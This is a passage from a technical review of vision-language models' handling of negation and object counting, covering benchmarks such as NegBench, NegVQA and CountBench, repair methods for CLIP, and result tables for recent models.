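The kitchen without a toaster now ranks first. Reflection also keeps the scores in the same range as those of affirmative captions. Putting a minus sign in front of $e$ would reverse the order too, but the scores would be negative, so "no toaster" would rank below almost any affirmative caption. If a caption negates several objects, the method uses the one with the strongest evidence of being present, since a single chair makes "no chair and no table" false.

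For captions that also affirm something, the correction is gentler:

$$A'=A+0.3\,(c-e)\,\sigma$$

Here $A$ is the score for the affirmed part, and $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $A$, so the correction has less effect when the image doesn't match the affirmed part. If both kitchens score 0.24 for "a kitchen" and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the one with the toaster drops to 0.231 and the other rises to about 0.248.

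The main results come from a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. On NegBench's four-way questions, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 82.4% for COCO and from 27.6% to 93.0% for VOC2007.

These scores depend partly on access to the competing answers, which lets the method replace its fixed reference with the average evidence for all the objects mentioned in the four options. For the photograph of a motorbike with no person, if the evidence is 0.30 for a motorbike and 0.16 for a person, the average is 0.23. "No person" then gets 0.23 − 0.16 = +0.07 and "no motorbike" gets −0.07, which the method converts to the scale of the other scores. The method only has to determine which of the two objects matches better, without a general standard for a high score. Without access to the competing answers, accuracy was 74.6% on COCO and 81.4% on VOC2007,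 so most of the improvement remains. These lower figures are a better guide to performance in search, where a query has no competing captions.

With OpenAI's original CLIP, the full method scored 84.5% on COCO questions with a purely negated answer. In a control experiment that took the evidence for the denied objects from an unrelated picture, it still scored 48.6%. This suggests that the fair baseline for those questions is nearer 50% than 25%, because the method often narrows the choice to the negated options before it uses any evidence about the denied object.

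The method is also weak against wrong captions that affirm one object in the picture and deny another that is also there, such as "a car but no bus" for a street with both. A good match for the car can outweigh the small penalty for the bus. Replacing one wrong option with such a caption lowered accuracy on COCO from 78.7% to 60.0% when the method had access to the competing answers, and from 70.3% to 60.2% when it didn't.

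The penalty for the denied object does little to improve search. With OpenAI's CLIP, the full method raised the share of negated COCO captions that ranked the right picture first from 25.0% to 33.3%. Of that 8.3-point gain, 6.8 points came from deleting the negated phrase and combining two phrasings of the query, and 1.5 came from the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that a model can do well on an ordinary collection while ignoring negation.

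### Other ways to repair a frozen model

Aggarwal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing what’s not there*, remove only the part of the query's vector that points towards the denied object, then add a fixed correction that puts the result back among ordinary text embeddings. They found that the simplest method, subtracting the object's whole vector from the query, fails because CLIP's embeddings mix concepts together.

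In one test, the researchers classified photographs of ten kinds of object using only captions of the form "This image does not depict a truck". Ordinary CLIP chose the caption that denied the actual object 89.8% of the time. After the correction it did so 10.2% of the time, which is about chance. A score at chance means that the model now ignores the denied object, as Kim and colleagues argue. The researchers present the score as good understanding because it equals chance, but a model that understood the captions would almost never choose the false one.

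Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, treat negation as a region. For "a dog but not on grass", they look for vectors close to the affirmed part, $e_a$, and far from the denied part, $e_n$, then take the centre of that region as the new query:

$$d\propto\sin\!\left(\phi+\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)e_a-\sin\!\left(\phi-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)e_n$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two text vectors and $\phi$ is the radius of the neighbourhood around each. If the cosine is 0.8 between the text vectors and 0.9 at the edge of each neighbourhood, $\theta$ is 37 degrees and $\phi$ is 26 degrees. The new query then lies about 7 degrees beyond "dog", on the side away from "grass".

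The researchers justify using a region with what they present as a proof that no single vector can score all pictures of cats below all other pictures by a clear margin. The proof shows only that the score separating the two groups can't be above zero. A vector pointing directly away from "cat" could still separate them by giving cats negative scores and unrelated pictures scores near zero. Their method also ends with a single vector, which is practical because a search engine can look it up like any other query. When they passed this vector to an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, the share of pictures that showed the wanted thing and omitted the negated one rose from 27.3% to 59.7%.

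The remaining methods either leave the query's vector unchanged or add a separate penalty to the score. Pokhrel and colleagues describe PeakPatch, which corrects the score with a small network that reads CLIP's intermediate layers. Kim and colleagues subtract the denied object's direction from the query, then lower the score of any picture that matches the denied object better than it matches the affirmed objects. The table compares four approaches on NegBench's questions, using figures that Pokhrel and colleagues compiled for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32.

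| | What it changes | What it needs | COCO (%) | VOC2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | nothing | nothing | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| Regions (Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues) | query vector | a language model to split the caption, a tuned threshold | 66.3 | 81.1 |
| Subtraction (Aggarwal and colleagues) | query vector | a rule-based parser | 72.5 | 78.6 |
| Intermediate features (PeakPatch) | match score | a small trained network | 74.3 | 65.5 |
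| Evidence scoring, one caption at a time | match score | a small text network, a reference value | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| Evidence scoring, all four options | match score | the same, plus the competing answers | 78.7 | 91.5 |

Kim and colleagues used the LAION-2B version of CLIP and scored 79.5% on COCO and 92.1% on VOC2007. With the same model, evidence scoring did worse than this without access to the competing answers and slightly better with access to them. On COCO-Confusion, where every picture contains the wanted object, their penalty raised the score from 73.2% with subtraction alone to 82.8%. They attribute the gain to a limit on single vectors, arguing that a single query vector can stop the denied object from raising a picture's score but can never make it lower the score. But subtracting more than the query's full component for the denied object would make that component negative, and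 the object would then lower the score. The limit therefore applies to the amount they subtract, not to every possible correction of the query.

Two further methods add a term that pushes pictures away from the denied content. *Negation Matters* (2026) does this within the region method, with no training. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one small module to predict the vector of the denied content and another to set the strength of the push, which is stronger for "no" than for "may not be". This system scored between 34.5% and 35.9% on the COCO questions, below the 39% that others report for unmodified CLIP. The test set-ups evidently differ, though, since NegCLIP scored 10.2% in this paper and more than 26% elsewhere.

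Most of these methods must first find the negation in the text. Aggarwal and colleagues report that their parser makes errors on phrases like "clearly not present" in the middle of a sentence, and on negations that use no negation word. These errors may matter less for plain queries. On 120 annotated captions, Pokhrel and colleagues found no clear difference in retrieval results among their trained network, a simple rule-based parser and human annotation.

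### "No skier" and "a skier not looking at the camera"

Almost all of these results concern the absence of an object. For "a room with no skier", a picture should score lower if it shows a skier. But every correct picture for "a skier not looking at the camera" contains a skier. With the numbers from the toaster example, reflecting the skier's score would rank pictures without a skier (0.25) above pictures with one (0.14). A picture should instead score lower if the skier is looking at the camera, and detecting a skier doesn't show whether they are.

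Pokhrel and colleagues distinguish four kinds of negation by what is negated: the existence of an object, an attribute or state, an event, or a relation. For all four, they tried splitting the caption into two texts and comparing the picture with each. "A silver refrigerator that is not open" becomes "silver refrigerator" and "silver refrigerator that is open", and the score is how well the picture matches the first text minus how well it matches the second. They tested this on NegRefCOCOg, the two-way test from the previous section, where chance is 50%.

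| What the phrase denies | Example | Phrases | CLIP (%) | Two-text comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | a room with no chair | 246 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| Attribute or state | a bird that is not fully visible | 58 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| Event | a skier not looking at the camera | 83 | 51.8 | 61.5 |
| Relation | a fruit not in a bowl | 22 | 45.5 | 63.6 |

With 31 phrases of other kinds included, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.7%, which could easily be chance. A second version of the text network reached 64.1%, about the same as the best retrained models on this test, but that gain could also be chance. The comparison can work only if CLIP's scores for an open and a closed refrigerator differ reliably. The drop on attributes suggests that such scores often don't, although 58 phrases is a small sample.

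Steering doesn't depend on detecting an object, so it might extend to these cases. On the previous section's ten queries for unusual pictures, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", the first result was right for eight with steering, only two more than with ordinary CLIP.

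## Negated questions put to generative models: NegVQA

People usually use negation with a generative VLM when they ask it a question, such as "Which animal is not standing?" *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) tested 20 models from seven families on 7,379 such questions. Every model did worse on these than on the same questions without the negation, by an average of 29.7 percentage points. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier. A 2026 model with 8 billion parameters roughly equals the best of them, which had 72 billion.

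### How the right answer flips

The questions come from VMCBench, a collection of 9,018 multiple-choice questions about photographs, charts, documents and text in images. GPT-4o added a negation to each one, and the researchers dropped those it judged impossible to negate, such as "Find the value of x." They then kept the right answer and one random wrong answer, and swapped their roles:

| | Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
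|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Who wrote this book? | Samuelis Pufendorfii | Joannem Amstelodami |
| Negated | Who did not write this book? | Joannem Amstelodami | Samuelis Pufendorfii |

Of 100 negated questions that they checked by hand, 97 were correct.

Random guessing scores 50%. A model that ignores "not" does worse, because it gives the same answer to the original and negated versions of a question, so it gets the negated one wrong whenever it got the original right. If it answers 90% of the original questions correctly, it will score 10% on the negated ones.

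Zhang and colleagues describe the task as a combination of two skills, answering the original question and applying the negation. Suppose a model has the right answer to the original with probability $p$ and, independently, applies the negation with probability $n$. With two options, it succeeds if it gets both steps right or both wrong, so its accuracy on negated questions is

$$a=np+(1-n)(1-p)$$

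Since the study measured $a$ and $p$, we can solve for $n$. The last column of the table gives the resulting $n$ for four of the families.

| | Original (%) | Negated (%) | Negations applied, by the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 1B | 80.7 | 32.2 | 21 |
| Molmo 72B | 87.5 | 74.5 | 83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.3 | 40.3 | 30 |
| Cambrian 8B | 83.8 | 55.7 | 58 |
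| Cambrian 13B | 83.6 | 50.3 | 50 |
| Cambrian 34B | 87.4 | 59.9 | 63 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 85.4 | 53.4 | 55 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.8 | 57.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 92.2 | 72.7 | 77 |

The estimates are rough because a model that chose at random whenever a question contained "not" would get an estimate of 50%, the same as a model that applied half the negations.

The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89 right. They attributed nine of their errors to missing specialist knowledge and two to faulty questions, so negation apparently caused none. Missing knowledge can't explain most of Qwen2-VL 72B's errors on the negated questions, because the model answered 92.2% of the original questions correctly.

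### The U-shaped curve

Zhang and colleagues report "a hint of a U-shaped scaling trend", in which accuracy on negated questions falls as models get larger and then recovers. They attribute this to the ability to answer questions improving steadily with model size, while the ability to apply negation stays low at first and then rises quickly.

The formula shows how this could produce a U. When $n$ is below one half, a higher $p$ lowers $a$, so getting better at the original questions makes a model worse at the negated ones. Take three invented models of increasing size:

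- $p=0.6$, $n=0.2$: $a=0.12+0.32=0.44$
- $p=0.8$, $n=0.2$: $a=0.16+0.16=0.32$
- $p=0.9$, $n=0.8$: $a=0.72+0.02=0.74$

This explains how a model as capable as Molmo 1B can score far below chance, but it fits the measured curves less well. Cambrian has the clearest U-shaped curve, yet its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed between 8B and 13B, so better answering can't have caused the dip. According to the formula, the 13B model applied the negation less often. The same is true of LLaVA-1.5, whose accuracy rose by one point on the original questions but fell by nearly eight on the negated ones.

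The U shape is also uncommon. Molmo and Qwen2-VL improved with each increase in size, as did two families with only two sizes each. VILA, the paper's other named example, rose overall with one dip, scoring 39.6%, 56.7%, 51.4% and 73.2% on general questions as it grew. Both Cambrian and VILA use Llama 3 in their 8B versions and the older Vicuna in their 13B versions, so their dips may have more to do with the language model than with size.

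### What LLaVA's lead over CLIP implies

LLaVA outperforms the CLIP models on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, even though it also uses a CLIP image encoder. This suggests that the CLIP models' errors come from the text side, where LLaVA uses a language model, Vicuna, instead of CLIP's text encoder.

But LLaVA and CLIP differ in more than their text encoders. LLaVA receives a vector for every patch of the picture, while CLIP's score uses one vector for the whole picture. LLaVA also receives all four options together and can compare them. Pokhrel and colleagues' repair of frozen CLIP is stronger evidence, because it left the image embedding unchanged and still corrected most of the errors on COCO questions.

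Adding a language model doesn't solve the problem either, since both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored below chance on NegVQA. NegVQA puts the negation in the question, so the model has to reject the answer that the picture suggests, whereas NegBench puts it in the options, where a model can check each statement against the picture. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too few examples of negation, as only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

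### Newer models on the same questions

*Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports the most recent NegVQA scores. It also introduces 1,000 questions that express absence or exclusion without the words "not", "no" or "without". The table gives percentage accuracy with the question alone and with the paper's prompting method.

| | NegVQA, question alone | NegVQA, with method | Implicit negation, question alone | Implicit negation, with method |
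|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B (2025) | 61.2 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B (2025) | 51.0 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| InternVL3 8B (2025) | 65.1 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (2025) | 70.6 | 75.5 | 50.5 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 8B (2026) | 73.2 | 76.3 | 60.6 | 66.6 |

Small models have improved a lot, but none of these has reached the human score of 89%. There seem to be no published NegVQA results for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they match humans.

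The method reduces a question to a pattern, such as "Which X is not Y?", and shows the model three solved questions of a similar kind. The model writes a one-sentence strategy, which the program places before every question with that pattern. A fixed rule was less reliable. When Cai and colleagues told the models to answer the positive question and then choose the other option, Qwen3-VL 2B fell from 51.0% to 29.8%, perhaps because it often stopped after answering the positive question.

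Much of the gain may come from learning how the test works. According to one generated strategy, the correct answer is "the option that specifies the incorrect attribute or action", which is how the researchers built the answers. A strategy written for a randomly chosen pattern still raised InternVL3 8B to 76.1%, so most of its 14-point gain didn't depend on matching the strategy to the question.

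### Questions without options

When a question has only two options, rejecting one leaves the other. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) removed the options in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, so a model has to come up with its own answer. If a shirt is blue, any other colour is a good answer to "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" They used only questions that a model had answered correctly without negation, and measured how often its answer changed when they added negation. The table covers the two benchmarks with images, GQA and PTR.

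| Answers that changed (%) | GQA (photographs) | PTR (parts of objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.3 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 72.5 |

In the remaining cases the model repeated its original answer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 38.6% of the questions about photographs, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 26.3%, so the problem persists in commercial models from 2026. When answers changed, at least 93% of the new ones were of the right kind, such as another colour. The questions are odd, and a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake.

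This measure comes close to isolating the second skill, $n$, because it leaves out questions a model couldn't answer in the first place. In Gemma 3, that skill grows with model size, with no dip.

The models made the same mistake without any image, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" They repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of several models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, and found that negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer (the answer to the question without the negation). Other components promote the right category and a default member of it, such as "Paris" for capitals. The model never uses the original answer to work out what to exclude, so it repeats that answer if the weakening is too slight or if the default is the same answer. One component's attention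 to the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

Their remedy trains the model to exaggerate the change that it already makes. A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. The target scores are

$$\text{target}=\text{logit}(x)+\beta\,\big[\text{logit}(x^{\text{neg}})-\text{logit}(x)\big]$$

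where $x$ is the original question, $x^{\text{neg}}$ is the negated one and $\beta$ is at least 1. Suppose "blue" scores 10 and "red" 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one (invented numbers). Blue still wins. With $\beta=2$ the targets become 6 for blue and 8 for red. The method picks the smallest $\beta$ that gives an alternative a sufficient lead, and it demands a larger lead when the model was more confident of its original answer.

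Training on factual questions without images raised the share of changed answers on those questions from 58.1% to 96.6%. The average across the other five benchmarks, including both visual ones, rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. This is further evidence that much of the problem comes from how the language model handles the question. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) reports similar difficulties with satellite and aerial images. Its remedy also enlarges an existing difference, here between a model's outputs for a negated query and for the same query with the negation hidden.

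Saying what is missing from a scene without being told what to look for is a harder, open-ended task. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe absences that make a scene dangerous, such as a missing guard on an angle grinder. Out of a possible 100, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 49.7, Claude Opus 4.8 48.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash 42.5 and GPT-5.4 42.1. The models left out far more than they got wrong. When GPT-5.4 named a missing object, it was right 75.3% of the time, but it named only 34.7% of the missing objects on the reference list.

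Jiang and colleagues blame affirmation bias, but the test also requires knowledge of hazards, and a model may have mentioned fewer hazards than the reference captions do. Their check on older scoring methods is clearer. They deleted the negation words from the reference captions, which reversed the meaning, and the altered captions scored 91.6 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. No model's captions scored above 47.5.

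### Chest X-rays

No published test seems to cover how generative models released in 2026 handle negation on medical images. The best evidence comes from *CXR-ContraBench*, which tested models from 2025 or earlier. In its most direct test, models choose which finding is present on an X-ray from three options: a visible finding, the same finding with "no" in front, and a different finding. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

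| | Correct (%) | Chose the "no" option (of 235) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.2 | 153 |
| MedGemma 4B | 31.5 | 153 |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.9 | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 25 |

On a much larger set of 135,754 questions, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2.5-VL chose the negated option more than 62% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the negated option with a finding that was not present, using 210 matched questions. MedGemma 4B's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 56.7%, so the word "no" had caused many of its errors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.7%, perhaps because it could usually rule out the "no" option but had more trouble ruling out a named condition.

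A simple program can correct the original errors by changing "no consolidation" to "consolidation" whenever the question asks what is present. This raised MedGemma 4B's score to 96.6%, which overstates how well the model recognises disease because two of the three options name the right finding, making that finding easy to guess. The model's score of 56.7% without that clue is a better estimate.

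## Counting objects: from CountBench to mixed shapes and crowded scenes

CLIP is bad at counting objects, and *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues, 2023) suggests two reasons. Captions seldom give an exact number for more than six objects, because people write "a group of" or "many" instead. Even when captions give a number, contrastive training hardly rewards counting, since matching the nouns to the image is usually enough. Generative VLMs have since become much better at counting small numbers of objects, but larger numbers, mixed categories and hidden objects still cause many errors.

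### Teaching CLIP to count to ten

Paiss and colleagues first needed captions with correct numbers, which they collected from the web in three steps:

1. They kept captions containing a number word from "two" to "ten". Digits and larger numbers mostly belonged to dates, times and addresses.
2. An object detector counted the objects of each kind in the picture. The researchers assumed that the caption's number referred to the most common kind, and kept the picture only if the two numbers agreed.
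3. They evened out the numbers as far as they could, because about a thousand times as many pictures passed the filter for "two" as for "ten". They used about 37,000 pictures for each number from two to six, but had only about 7,000 for seven and 1,500 for ten.

Without the third step, a model could reduce its loss by preferring common numbers whatever the picture showed.

They then fine-tuned CLIP with an extra loss. For each picture in the counting set, a program replaced the number in the caption with a random wrong one, so that "three dogs" might become "six dogs". If $s_k$ is the match score of picture $k$ with its true caption and $s_k^-$ its score with the altered one, the counting loss over $N$ pictures is

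$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_k}+e^{s_k^-}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{\,s_k^--s_k}\right)$$

The second form shows that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Recognising the dogs raises both scores about equally, so it does little to lower the loss, and the model has to use the number. Unlike NegCLIP's developers, Paiss and colleagues kept the altered captions out of CLIP's ordinary loss so that they could control the weight of the counting loss.

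To measure the result, they built CountBench, a set of 540 web images with 60 for each number from two to ten. The model scores each image against nine versions of its caption, one per number, and is correct if the right caption scores highest. Chance accuracy is 11%. The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Extra training | Accuracy (%) | Average error (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 1.53 |
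| General web captions | 32.9 | 1.44 |
| Filtered counting captions, ordinary loss | 44.3 | 0.97 |
| Counting loss, any caption with a number word | 49.8 | 1.28 |
| Counting loss, filtered counting captions | 75.9 | 0.49 |

The filter and the loss work much better together. Compared with training on general captions, the filter alone added 11 points and the loss alone 17, but the combination added 43. The loss treats the caption's number as correct, so captions with a wrong number teach the model to miscount.

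The fine-tuned model did about as well as before on most ordinary classification tests. With the new text encoder, the image generator Imagen produced the requested number of objects, from two to ten, in 50.2% of images, up from 20.0%. The researchers gave only examples for image search, so the gain there is unknown.

Generative VLMs have since nearly solved CountBench. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed developer-reported scores for six models, which averaged 97.0%. The highest was 97.8%, for Qwen3.5-27B. But CountBench is easy in some respects. Many of its images with larger numbers of objects show simple collections, such as icons, instead of real scenes. Peinl, Tischler and colleagues point out in *SITUATE* (2026) that many of the images with nine objects share a visual pattern, which a model could learn to recognise without counting. Models may also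 have seen some of the images in training.

### Mixing shapes

VLMCountBench removes most of what makes objects in photographs hard to count. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, drew triangles, squares and circles with black outlines on a white background. The shapes in an image are all the same size and don't overlap. Each image contains one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each kind, and the model has to count each kind. The benchmark has 200 questions at each of these three levels.

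Accuracy is the share of these numbers that are exactly right. If a model gets the circles right but the triangles and squares wrong, it scores one third for that image. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Accuracy (%) | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| GLM-4.5V | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |
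| Gemma 3 27B | 26 | 21 | 22 |

When there was only one kind of shape, even the best model miscounted 40% of the time, though it was usually close, with an average error of 4% of the true number. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models count reliably in this setting, which is fair only if an approximate answer is good enough.

The drop with three kinds is larger than it looks, because the score gives credit for partly correct answers. If Qwen2.5's errors on the three shapes were independent, it would get all three numbers right in about 9% of images (0.45³).

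Mixing shapes makes counting a compositional task. When all the shapes are triangles, a model can estimate their number from how full the canvas looks. But "seven triangles and fifteen circles" and "fifteen triangles and seven circles" contain the same words and describe the same total number of shapes, so a model can distinguish them only by binding each number to the right shape.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from binding. Each added kind brings as many as 20 more shapes, so the average image has about 10 shapes at the first level, 21 at the second and 31 at the third. Counting may get harder just because there are more shapes. Comparing images of twelve triangles with images of four each of three shapes would separate the two effects, but Guo and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

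Giving the shapes random colours helped GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, perhaps because it made individual shapes easier to tell apart, but it hurt Qwen2.5 and Ernie 4.5. Varying their sizes generally had less effect.

Prompts that divided the task into steps did not help. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 was 47% accurate when told to count the left half of the image, then the right half, and add the results, and 35% accurate when told to count one kind of shape at a time. They compare both figures with the model's 60% on images with a single kind of shape. If they tested the new prompts on images with mixed shapes, as their examples suggest, part of the drop is due to the mix of shapes. The prompts also asked for a short answer in a fixed format, which left the models little room to write down intermediate totals.

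All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. Peinl and colleagues note that Guo and colleagues did not publish their images, which may be why newer models have no scores on the test.

### Larger numbers and favourite answers

Newer models still have trouble counting objects of one kind when there are more of them. Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) made 2,600 five-second videos for *CountVideoBench*, each showing between 5 and 50 identical cubes or spheres. The objects stay still while the camera turns, and in 83% of the videos at least one leaves the view. A model therefore has to combine several frames without missing an object or counting it twice.

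The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact number for 27.6% of the videos. On a smaller set of 104 videos, people who saw the same ten frames as the models were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models.

GPT-5.4 scored 25.7% overall. It was right for 95% of the videos with five objects but only 7% of those with twenty. Its answers were usually close. They were off by 1.7 objects on average, and 70.5% were within 10% of the true number. A model like this may be good enough to estimate the size of a crowd, but not to check stock.

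Accuracy did not always fall steadily as the number of objects grew. LLaVA-Video-7B was right for 95% of videos with twenty objects and 94% of those with fifty, but for none with forty, because it never answered "40". It answered "20" for 716 videos, although only 100 contained twenty objects. Its five most common answers made up about 80% of the total, so its high scores at twenty and fifty don't show that it can count that far. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used a much wider range of numbers, but they also gave some numbers far more often than the neighbouring ones.

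Chapus and colleagues could see this pattern because they used the same number of videos for every count. In the nine earlier video benchmarks they examined, the median true count was five or less, and the three most common answers covered 45% to 93% of the videos. A model could therefore do well on such a benchmark and still fail on videos where the true count is twenty.

Models can also overuse certain answers with still images. Peinl and colleagues found that, on rendered scenes, Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right 39% of the time for five objects, 19% for six and 35% for seven. It answered "five" to 24 of the 31 questions with six objects.

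### Hidden objects

Occlusion makes counting harder in a different way, because the correct count may include completely hidden objects. In a pile of blocks, a visible block on the third layer usually has two hidden blocks beneath it. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes counting blocks in such piles among its 388 visual questions, which need little language or specialist knowledge. The table gives the results for its three counting tasks.

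| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in a 3D pile | 20.5 | 15.9 | 100 |
| Matching patterns | 61.4 | 25.7 | 92.7 |
| Clusters | 66.7 | 44.4 | 88.9 |

Gemini had the best block-counting score of any model in the study, at 20.5%. Judging from the scores, this task probably has only about 22 questions, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between models and people is much too large to be chance.

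Longer reasoning does not always help models count blocks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B on an object made of 12 blocks. Both models answered correctly without reasoning. With longer reasoning, one model's answer went from 12 to 13 and then 9, and the other's changed to 14. The models repeatedly revised their descriptions of the blocks' arrangement as they reasoned. This is a single example, and reasoning raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's overall score on BabyVision from 19.5% to 22.2%.

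Occlusion in photographs can also make the right answer debatable. One question in TallyQA, a large set of counting questions about photographs, asks for the number of motorcycles. According to Peinl and colleagues, the official answer includes one that is completely hidden, and the only sign of it is the head of a person who seems to be riding it. A model that counts only visible motorcycles would be marked wrong.

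### Training on more counting examples

Peinl and colleagues tried to improve counting with training data. Their dataset, SITUATE, contains computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres, cones and cylinders on and around a table. The questions can be about a particular shape, colour or location. In one version of the dataset, the answers include the addition, for example that two cones on the table, three to the right of it and one in front of it make six.

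They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on about 23,000 of these questions, on a similar number from PixMo (a set of counting questions about photographs), or on an equal mix of the two. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four tests, with the larger Qwen3-VL 32B for comparison.

| Test | No extra training | SITUATE | PixMo | Mixture | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITUATE | 36.3 | 50.3 | 27.3 | 52.7 | 79.2 |
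| PixMo | 51.8 | 35.6 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| CountBench | 81.9 | 47.1 | 85.1 | 81.9 | 92.3 |
| TallyQA (hard selection) | 25.5 | 21.7 | 28.7 | 27.5 | 33.1 |
| Average | 48.9 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 69.9 |

The mixture has the best average of the three training sets, but only because of its score on SITUATE's own test. PixMo alone did better on the other three tests. Training on SITUATE alone made the model much worse at counting in other kinds of image, partly because it had learned to add up groups and sometimes included groups that weren't there. For example, when asked about blue cubes, it included two nonexistent blue cones in its total.

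A second version of SITUATE gave short answers without the addition. Training on it raised the PixMo score from 51.8% to 54.4%, which Peinl and colleagues present as evidence that the training carries over to photographs. With 527 test questions, a gain of this size could be due to chance, and the CountBench score fell to 67.4%. Qwen3-VL 32B did better than every fine-tuned model on all four tests, so users may benefit more from a newer and larger model than from extra training.

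### Adding a detector

An object detector draws a box around every object it recognises and gives each box a confidence score. A program can then count the objects by counting the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave the detector's results to a generative VLM as text. For a photograph with two bowls, the prompt gives each bowl's location and confidence in a line such as "bowl 1 lower-left: 0.95". The VLM also receives the image, so it can correct the list.

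They tested this on photographs with yes-or-no questions such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?", where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The table shows the results for Ovis2.5-2B, the most accurate of their five small VLMs.

| | Accuracy (%) | Time per question (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 74.7 | 10.0 |
| Detector alone | 72.8 | 0.1 |
| VLM with the detector's list in the prompt | 81.3 | 7.8 |
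| VLM and detector joined inside the network, with further training | 78.0 | 7.7 |

The simple list worked better than joining the networks, and it saved time because the VLM spent less of its reasoning rechecking the picture. Three of the other models gained between 6.2 and 7.5 points, while the fifth, InternVL3.5-1B, fell from 64.0% to 62.5%.

The list has to be accurate, because VLMs tend to rely on text in the prompt even when it is wrong. In a separate test, Chen, Shao and colleagues added a false description to the prompt, and counting accuracy fell by 16 to 34 points. When they lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the list included more false detections, and Ovis2.5-2B scored 15 points lower than with the original list and worse than with no list. A high threshold can exclude real objects. In one photograph of young people skateboarding, the list included one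 skateboard but left out two others because the detector's confidence in them was too low.

The detector may also have had an advantage in this test, because some of the photographs come from COCO, the standard training set for detectors of this kind. The 72.8% may therefore not carry over to other images.

### Pointing, marking and running code

Other remedies let the VLM keep track of the objects itself. If it points at each object before answering, the answer is the number of points, and a person can check whether it missed an object or counted one twice. Chen, Shao and colleagues report that Molmo2-4B rose only from 67.4% to 71.1% in its "pointing mode", compared with 74.9% when it had the detector's list. They describe this mode as drawing boxes on the picture, so it may not be a direct test of pointing.

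Marking the picture can help in a similar way, as the numbered rows that Izadi and colleagues drew across images did for GPT-4o.

A model that can run code can also crop and enlarge parts of the image, or have a program count the separate shapes. On VLMCountBench's clean white canvases, a short program could count them almost perfectly. The best evidence that running code helps comes from BabyVision. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B (2026) reports 65.7% on the full test without "CI" (presumably a code interpreter) and 85.6% with it. The gain was much smaller for a related model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which rose from 64.7% to 70.4%.

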